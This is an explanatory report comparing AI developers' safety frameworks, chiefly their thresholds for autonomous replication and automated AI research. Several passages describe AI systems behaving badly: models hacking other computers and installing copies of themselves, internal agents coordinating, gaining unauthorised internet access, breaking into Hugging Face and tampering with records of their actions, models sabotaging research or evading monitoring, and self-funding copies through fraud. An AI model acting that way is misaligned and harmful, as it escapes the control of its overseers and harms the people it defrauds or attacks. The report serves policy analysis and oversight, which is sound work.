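# Autonomy and AI research thresholds in frontier developers' safety frameworks

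## The Seoul commitments and the two thresholds compared

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding and managing the most severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Almost all safety frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where the usual worry is that a person will misuse the model. They differ far more over two abilities that could be dangerous without anyone misusing the model. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money and computing power, and keep running without human help. The other is the ability to automate or speed up AI research.

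### Frameworks and capability thresholds

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to that comparison, METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

At the centre of most frameworks is a conditional promise, or "if-then commitment" in the language of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. An invented example: if our model can find an unknown flaw in a power station's control software and exploit it without human help, then we will move the model's weights to servers that only a few named employees can reach, and we will sell access only to customers we have vetted. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has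 them, and enough computing power, can run the model.)

The "if" half of the rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" half specifies those safeguards, such as security, monitoring and restrictions on use. A model can cross the threshold without ever having carried out an attack, because the rule concerns what it can do. The company therefore has to test for the ability, typically before release and often during training.

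*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good rule of this kind would need. The company should state how much risk it will accept and explain why the promised safeguards keep the risk below that level. It should set the threshold with a margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commit to pausing if the safeguards are not ready in time. Few real rules come close to this standard. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Much of the shortfall came from wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept such commitments. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company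 may do more or less than its framework says. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, credited the leading developers with fuller frameworks by July 2026 but still judged that the policies had "weak teeth".

### Autonomous replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), which several frameworks use, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It refers to a cluster of skills: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to new obstacles outside the laboratory. In practice, a model would have to earn or steal the means to use other computers, move its weights onto them, start the copy, and keep it running when a bill fell due or an administrator tried to remove it, all without a person arranging the next step.

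Self-replication is dangerous because humans could lose the ability to shut a model down. When an ordinary AI product misbehaves, the company that runs it can withdraw it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research showed models breaking into other computers and installing working copies of themselves. It points out that such a system can't be contained at a single place, because every copy has to be disabled. A self-sustaining model would also need an income, which developers expect it might get through crime. OpenAI's description of the ability includes resisting shutdown and breaking the law on a scale that adds up to severe harm, whether on a user's instruction or on the model's own initiative. Replication is therefore relevant to deliberate misuse as well as to loss of control, the situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change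 or shut down an AI system.

The usual explanation for why a model would replicate itself unprompted is instrumental convergence, the theory that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. A replication threshold covers only whether a model is able to replicate, not whether it would tend to do so.

The evidence on whether models can replicate autonomously has changed quickly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 studies and rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies that addressed it had conflicting results. Their review covers only models available by mid-2025, before Palisade's demonstration. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) added results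 from the third quarter of 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding that several of the component skills were improving, though only in controlled and simplified settings. Palisade showed that models can do the hacking and copying under at least some conditions, but not how long the copies would last against people trying to remove them.

### Automated AI research

AI research here means the work of making better models, including writing code, designing and running experiments, preparing training data, and deciding which ideas to give more computing time. A model can automate anything from a little of this work to all of it, and developers that set an AI research threshold place it at different points between a very good assistant and a replacement for the research staff.

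Helping to build a weapon leads to an identifiable kind of harm, whereas *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes faster AI research as a capability with no single harm pathway of its own. It could instead make other risks worse, including concentration of power and loss of control. Developers reason similarly in their frameworks. Amazon warns that automated research could hasten the development of models with greater abilities in weapons and cyberattack, and Google DeepMind warns that powerful models could be developed unsafely or spread. Both worry that dangerous abilities will arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them.

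Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, give the fullest recent statement of the concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their argument rests on a feedback loop in which models that can do research act as extra researchers and produce better models, which amount to a still larger and faster research staff. If the loop compresses years of progress into months or less, they call it an intelligence explosion.

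Whether it would do so depends partly on the returns to research effort, which they write as *r*. The research workforce grows as models improve, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last, and *r* measures the balance between these two effects. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, from historical data on three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If research were fully automated, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

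Several constraints could hinder an explosion. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce one. Training runs can take three months or more, regardless of the researcher's ability. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which. Chan and colleagues accept all of this, and they judge that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start the loop, though newer systems were probably approaching it. According to their figures from Anthropic, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

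They expect three kinds of harm. First, society would have less time to prepare for each new ability. Second, humans who no longer did the research would lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, and a model with unintended goals could then corrupt the training of its successors. Third, a company or state that got far ahead of everyone else could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on it. The first and third harms would remain possible even if every model did exactly what its developer wanted.

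### How the two abilities come apart

A model can be an excellent researcher but unable to survive on its own. A company that uses it for research pays for its machines, opens its accounts and has engineers restart it when it crashes. The model can therefore do research without being able to earn money, deceive a hosting provider or hide from an administrator. Conversely, a model might be good enough at breaking into poorly defended servers to spread across them, yet have no useful idea about how to train a better model. AISI therefore tests the two as separate risk areas, with one set of simplified tasks for research and another for replication.

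The difference affects where a company should look for each risk. Developers use new models in their own research before outsiders see them, so an AI research threshold has to cover internal use, possibly long before release. Replication involves a model leaving the developer's control, whether it escapes on its own or someone else obtains the weights and runs it. A framework with only one of these thresholds may miss a model that has only the other ability.

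A sufficiently capable system could raise both concerns. Chan and colleagues recount an incident in which OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This was a containment failure rather than a case of replication or a research breakthrough. But Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents might keep operating outside their developer's infrastructure, in persistent networks that would be hard to shut down.

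### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Sixteen organisations signed initially. Ten were North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The government added more names on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, for a total of twenty.

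The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit. According to the policy archive AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories must set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must assess whether a model has passed a threshold and monitor how close it is. They must also explain how they chose their thresholds, take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and give specific examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all.

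The Seoul commitments do not prescribe any category of risk. They do not mention biological weapons, autonomous replication or AI research, and their one reference to cybersecurity concerns the protection of the companies' own unreleased weights. A threshold need not describe a capability. Signatories may define it by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached it. A company therefore does not break the commitments merely by setting neither a replication threshold nor an AI research threshold. Companies may change their approaches as the science evolves, but they must be open about the changes and explain them publicly.

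Governments were more specific than the companies. The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It recognises that severe risks could come from models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or inclined to evade human oversight. It lists "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as one means of evasion, but does not list automated AI research. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that the ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on proposals for shared thresholds before the French summit. The ministers' list did not bind the companies, which could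 still choose their own risks.

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. They warn that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can use its freedom to adopt a weaker trigger and still claim to honour much the same commitments as its competitors, who then come under pressure to follow. The case for leaving the choice open is that the science was young in 2024, and a fixed list might have directed attention to the wrong risks. That argument is weaker now for autonomy and AI research, because the evidence on both has improved.

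### The count in December 2025

When METR updated its comparison on 9 December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other eight signatories had not published a framework for severe risks, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

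Six of the twelve frameworks covered automated AI research as a separate risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. METR counted it among the three most common threats in the frameworks, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Only Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating programming and research, had a separate replication threshold, and it presented its capability levels as illustrative. OpenAI listed replication as a Research Category, its term for a risk still under study with no binding threshold. A few other frameworks addressed loss of control more broadly without singling out replication. The companies thus nearly reversed the choice ministers made in 2024, when they named replication and left out AI research.

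Several frameworks have changed since METR's count. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had published and updated fuller versions by July 2026. Anthropic has revised its policy most often. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026, versions 3.1 and 3.2 to April, and version 3.3 to May. Version 3.4 came after that.

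## Autonomous replication: who set a threshold and why most dropped it

In mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a separate replication threshold, but all three dropped it between October 2024 and April 2025. Their reasons differed, and none of them claimed that a model able to pay for and run its own copies would be safe. By December 2025, only Magic had a separate replication threshold.

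### The original thresholds

Anthropic (2023) set the first autonomous replication threshold in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named two general sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model, and models spreading and acting against their designers' intentions even though nobody meant any harm. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would move up to ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" in the laboratory.

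Anthropic defined "early signs" as passing half of a set of tasks, which it drew up with advice from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The tasks were simpler than real replication, and each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low to leave a margin of safety. It expected that a model at this level would probably be unable to survive in the outside world or get past even simple security. It was more worried that someone might steal the model and improve it. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic therefore mainly had to protect the weights against criminals and other non-state attackers, and to pause training if that protection was not ready.

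In the same policy, Anthropic sketched a more serious level, ASL-4. It covered a model that could clearly copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown indefinitely outside the laboratory, but that people could still stop with a focused effort. Anthropic called this an early guess and promised a proper definition before training any ASL-3 model.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed replication in a category named Model Autonomy, which had four levels from low to critical. The medium level included gathering resources, for instance by renting a server or finishing a paid freelance job. A model was critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", copy its own weights out past the security measures of the time, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI reasoned that people would struggle to control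 a model that could survive and replicate, and that the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down. If a model was still critical after OpenAI had applied its safeguards, the company could not develop it further.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. Its "Autonomy level 1" was a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. It applied to a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind classed this as a misuse risk. A criminal who ran such a model would have a tool that could do harm in many ways and pay for its own growth. The company left the decision about which safeguards each level required to a later version.

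Magic's threshold described a model that funds copies of itself through cybercrime, while OpenAI's required the model to make a profit but did not restrict how. Google DeepMind's definition specified rented hardware, so, read literally, it excluded a model that spread only across computers it had broken into. Anthropic avoided such questions by using a test score, but this tied its threshold to a list of tasks that it had called placeholders from the start. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had already replaced those tasks by October 2024, and that one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first.

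### Anthropic's checkpoint

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, changed the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a checkpoint, according to its changelog. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks on its own that would each take an expert two to eight hours.

The tasks were therefore about as difficult as before, but passing them had different consequences. Under version 1.0, a model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would test such a model further, prepare stronger safeguards faster, and aim to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to meeting it. It would also reconsider which thresholds it should have.

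Anthropic wrote that it had adopted the old threshold in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". This is consistent with Anthropic's first policy, in which it had said that a model with early signs of replication ability would probably not survive outside the laboratory.

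It does not, however, address the stronger ability in the ASL-4 sketch. Version 2.0 still mentions models that earn their own revenue and spend it on copies of themselves, in large operations that are hard to shut down. Anthropic set no threshold for this ability and said it would look at additional risks once a model reached the checkpoint. It also added an AI research threshold, with the same checkpoint as the early warning. If a model could not do the two-to-eight-hour tasks, Anthropic would assume that it could not automate research either.

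Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its summaries of versions 2.1 through 3.3 (May 2026) list changes to the thresholds on weapons and AI research but no new threshold on replication.

### Google DeepMind's footnote

Google DeepMind removed its entire Autonomy domain on 4 February 2025, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). According to a footnote to the table of thresholds, most of the advanced risk now fell under a new section on models that purposely undermine human control. As for misuse by people, the company's analysis suggested that "no heightened deployment mitigations would be necessary", and that ordinary restrictions on use would be enough, together with security at about level 2 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights.

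The point about security cannot explain why Google DeepMind removed the threshold, because in the same table it recommended level 2 for its thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it kept all of those. The claim about restrictions on use is a stronger reason, but Google DeepMind did not explain in the footnote what had changed in its analysis. Nine months earlier, it had written that a model at the removed threshold could, if misused, pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks".

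The new section on human control covers only part of what the old threshold did. Its levels concern whether a model can reason strategically and evade monitoring, but leave out whether it can earn money or keep copies of itself running. A model that is good at renting servers and running scams, and does both obediently for the gang that stole it, is not undermining its operator's control. But Google DeepMind had this kind of case in mind in 2024, when it classed autonomy as a misuse risk.

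Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three key updates, on security, the procedure for safeguards and deceptive models, but does not mention that the company had removed the Autonomy domain. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, still lacks the domain. The closest thing to it in that version is a remark that the security measures for research-capable models also guard against a model copying out its own weights.

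### OpenAI's five tests

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category with binding thresholds. Replication became a Research Category, as did "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to work on threat models (accounts of how the ability would lead to harm), develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible, but it does not promise to stop development or deployment. In 2023, a model's ability to survive and replicate was grounds for halting development. Under version 2, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, and OpenAI does not say what level of ability would lead it to do this.

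OpenAI's stated reason is that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. It added that both areas justified more research and could qualify as Tracked Categories later. Its blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists replication among the abilities that do not yet meet its criteria, but does not mention that the previous framework had given it a binding threshold.

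The criteria are five tests, and a risk has to pass all of them to be tracked:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which the ability would cause severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible version of events ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
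- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI does not say which of these tests replication failed, so readers have to infer it. An immature threat model counts against plausibility and severity, since both require a believable route to disaster. Measurability was probably in doubt too. OpenAI says that some Research Categories need more work "before they can be rigorously measured", while others do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other risks. Replication fits the first description better.

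It is harder to see how replication could fail the remaining two criteria. Computer worms were common long before 2021, but none could earn money or work out a new approach when an administrator blocked the old one. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that a model able to replicate itself would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down, which is close to a definition of irremediable harm.

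OpenAI's definition of replication requires the model to cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If a model pays for its copies by locking hospitals out of their computers and demanding a ransom, and the attacks need the kind of hacking that OpenAI tracks, the harm counts under cybersecurity rather than replication. Few scenarios fit the definition. The model would have to fund itself through something like fraud, and its copies would have to kill thousands of people or cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars without serious hacking or biological or chemical weapons. Magic's threshold, which is based on cybercrime, might largely fall outside OpenAI's definition.

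The exclusion reasonably stops OpenAI from counting one danger twice, but it also makes the severity test much harder to pass, because it leaves out the most obvious ways a replicating model could do great damage. Part of the old critical level survives in OpenAI's cybersecurity category. That category covers the risk that a model with long-range autonomy could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and it requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. These provisions address a model breaking out, but not what it could do to keep itself going afterwards.

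### Measured replication ability

AISI's *RepliBench*, a detailed test of replication, appeared in the same month as OpenAI's revision. It breaks the ability into four parts, tested through 20 families of tasks: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them on other machines, and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tried, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the families. It met the same bar on the hardest version of nine families.

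The models did well at renting cloud servers and copying weights out of weakly protected systems, but badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating yet, but that they could soon gain the ability if they improved in those weak areas or had human help.

Anthropic's first threshold also allowed ten tries and drew its line at half of the tasks. By a similar count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well over the line on the full set of families and just under it on the hardest versions. The tasks were different, so we can't know whether the model would have crossed the 2023 threshold. But models would have begun to cross a threshold of roughly that strictness in early 2025, a few months after Anthropic dropped its own. Whether this counts for or against the old threshold depends on whether Anthropic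 was right that abilities at this level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

Scores have risen quickly since. By late 2025, two models had passed 60% on AISI's replication tests. The website Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* gives the success rates for Palisade Research's demonstration in its title. AISI's and Palisade's figures are not directly comparable, because AISI mostly scores separate skills while Palisade scores the whole sequence from break-in to running copy.

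Neither set of scores shows how long the copies would last, and size is another obstacle. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins points out that a full language model is far harder to move than a small worm, and that the most powerful models need too much hardware for self-replication to be feasible at present. Watkins worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. The models' size and hardware needs are a good reason to doubt that the largest ones will soon spread across the internet. They are less reassuring about smaller models, which need fewer machines and may still be capable enough to run a fraud.

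### Do other thresholds cover the risk?

The best argument for dropping the replication threshold is that a model would cross a company's other thresholds first. To spread while people tried to stop it, a model would probably need strong hacking skills, which would put it over the cybersecurity threshold. The company would then already be guarding the weights and monitoring how people used the model, so a replication threshold that required the same precautions would mostly add paperwork.

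A similar argument applies to AI research. Google DeepMind judged level 2 security sufficient for a self-replicating model, but the same framework recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress and level 4 for one that can automate the whole research process. Anthropic expected that a model able to automate research would need more than ASL-3 security. If models learn to do research before they learn to replicate on their own, developers will already have stricter security in place than a replication threshold would have required. A model with bad intentions might also have no need to escape, since a company that relies on it for research already keeps it running.

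Both arguments assume that a model would cross one of the other thresholds before it could reach the outside world. But a model that can support itself with little hacking and no talent for research could get there without crossing either. METR considered this possibility in its analysis of rogue replication. It traced how a population of AI agents that no human controls could grow, from the moment their weights get out, through earning money and buying computing power, to hiding from the authorities, and found no decisive barrier to the population growing large. METR estimates that 5% of the existing market in business email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

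That example is a particular problem for OpenAI's definition because email fraud depends mostly on deceiving people, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in the same revision. Agents that funded themselves through email fraud would be among the few cases that the exclusion leaves to replication, where no binding threshold applies. METR's analysis does not establish whether they would cause harm on the scale OpenAI specifies, since a large population of fraudulent agents could be a costly nuisance without being a catastrophe. But the route to a large population is specific enough to examine, which weakens the complaint that the threat model is immature.

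The other thresholds also may not lead to the right safeguards. Refusing dangerous requests, vetting customers and closing suspicious accounts work only on the company's own servers, so they can't stop a copy running elsewhere. The cybersecurity and research thresholds do require good security, which makes it less likely that the weights get out, but they include no plan for what to do if that happens, such as how to recognise copies running elsewhere and whom to warn. Anthropic's first policy took a small step towards such a plan by saying that at ASL-3 the company would take part in a scheme for sharing information about replication threats with other laboratories. The original thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no equivalent, so restoring their old wording would not provide a plan.

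Live in the Future more bluntly accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of relaxing their rules as replication ability rose, during the same twelve months in which Palisade's success rates went from 6% to 81%. The dates do not support this. Anthropic demoted its threshold in October 2024 and OpenAI followed in April 2025, but Palisade published its results in 2026, so neither company was reacting to them. The article also overstates OpenAI's change when it says the company now treats replication as a research topic and not as a safety concern. OpenAI still describes replication as a possible source of severe harm.

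A fairer complaint is that the companies have been slow to respond to later developments. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 without restoring a replication level, and Anthropic's summaries of its revisions up to May 2026 do not mention one. OpenAI's position needs the most regular review, because its stated reason was that the threat models were not yet ready. AISI's and Palisade's results have made it hard to maintain that nobody can measure replication. But replication would also have to meet OpenAI's severity test, and as long as OpenAI assigns every harm that involves serious hacking to another category, better measurements alone are unlikely to make replication a Tracked Category.

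## Where six developers draw the line on AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all kept or added a threshold for AI research in the months when they dropped their replication thresholds. Microsoft, Amazon and Magic also cover AI research. Some of the six companies' thresholds describe a model that could take over a person's job, while others describe how much faster AI is improving, so a model could cross one kind long before the other.

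### Anthropic: from a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic introduced its AI research threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. A model could cross it either by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically speeding up "effective scaling", which combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements in the algorithms that use it. Anthropic set the threshold because rapid and unpredictable progress could outpace its ability to test for new dangers, and because a model that could automate AI research might soon be able to automate research in other fields.

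In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic turned the two conditions into separate thresholds. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. The split makes sense because a company could give all its junior work to a model and still progress at the old pace, if it was limited by the judgement of senior staff or the supply of chips for experiments.

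When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, however, it explained that the main threat at AI R&D-4, its threshold for entry-level automation, was that models would sabotage the company's work from the inside. This threat did not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

AI R&D-4 soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out the possibility was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the entry-level threshold. The timing alone does not show that Anthropic did this because a model was about to cross it. The new version covers sabotage under a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but the policy no longer has a threshold for models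 that can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic concedes in the current version that "it may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements.

Anthropic kept only the threshold on acceleration. In version 3.0, it described this as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, published that April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. The second would have put the threshold much earlier. Anthropic said publicly that the rewording did not significantly change the policy, although the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes".

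Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed in either of two cases:

- Replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- Acceleration: AI capabilities overall are improving at double the normal rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

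The threshold formally covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic now tests only for AI research, because current models are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to assess. It adds that AI research alone could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

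### Why doubling the pace turns 9 into 81

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scaling for that year is 9x (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scaling has to reach about 81x (9 × 9) in a year.

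Scaling compounds, so two normal years of progress at 9x a year is 81x. An 18x increase in one year is only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

With the same numbers, doubling researchers' productivity would less than double the overall rate of progress, because better research improves algorithms but does not by itself build more chips. Suppose AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, and algorithms improve at twice the usual rate as a result. Algorithms then become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient over the year, while computing power still grows threefold. Total effective scaling is 27x, or one and a half years of progress in one. To reach 81x with the normal supply of chips, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

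Even that is generous, since harder problems and scarce computing power may prevent a doubling of research effort from doubling algorithmic progress. If, hypothetically, the rate of algorithmic progress rose with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would give about 14x effective scaling, or 1.2 years of progress in one year. Researchers would have to become nine times as productive to reach 81x.

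To meet Anthropic's threshold, the current pace of progress has to be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, again without such a contribution. Excluding significant AI contributions keeps the threshold from rising as AI speeds up research. If each AI-assisted year became the new baseline, a company could accelerate every year without ever reaching double the previous year's pace.

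The July revision settled a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up progress but something else slows it down, so the overall pace stays level or falls. For example, a chip shortage might cut yearly effective scaling from 9x to 3x, and AI systems doing research might bring it back up to 9x. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown and the help from AI might cancel out and leave the trend unchanged. It wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI-driven progress feeds on itself, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

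The reasoning fits that aim, but it makes the acceleration test depend on the supply of chips as well as the model's ability. If the shortage ended, the same AI researchers could push the pace to 81x, and the model would cross the threshold without having improved. Anthropic can partly allow for this because the test also covers acceleration that it expects, but it would have to predict the supply of chips to do so.

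### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI uses two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Like Anthropic's baselines, the fixed year prevents researchers who have grown used to AI tools from treating that help as normal.

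High describes a gain in the staff's output, so a model can reach it without replacing anyone or inventing anything. OpenAI treats this level mainly as a warning that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and that the company should already have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the next level.

The next level, Critical, is fully automated AI research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator, meant to give early notice, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, visible only once research is already accelerating, is a model that causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks.

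If four weeks is one fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, a generation then took twenty weeks. OpenAI would produce between two and three generations a year at that pace, and thirteen at the Critical pace. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would get through six and a half generations in that time, which would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 rate. If it means three, OpenAI would make about one and a quarter years of progress at the 2024 rate.

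The baseline is less certain than the example suggests, because OpenAI doesn't specify which events mark the beginning and end of a generation. It released o1 in full on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, about nineteen weeks apart, which fits the example. But it had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and first announced o3 on 20 December, fourteen weeks later. One fifth of that is less than three weeks.

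OpenAI set the Critical level because new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, could appear faster than its current oversight practices could identify and deal with them. The same concern explains why it gave self-improvement binding thresholds when it demoted replication. It judged rapid acceleration to be a plausible, new and potentially irremediable risk, and it already had separate tests for self-improvement.

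These thresholds may not last much longer. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that the model had reached that threshold, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

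### Does OpenAI's Critical threshold come too late?

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, made three main objections to the Critical level: it comes too late, OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it, and nobody can measure it.

The complaint about timing rests on the same arithmetic. Six months at five times the normal speed is two and a half years of progress, which the critic rounds to about three. The critic expects the pace to have passed fivefold by then. The post contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling. On Anthropic's example scale, half a year of normal progress is 3x effective scaling and half a year at double speed is 9x. Half a year at five times the speed is 243x.

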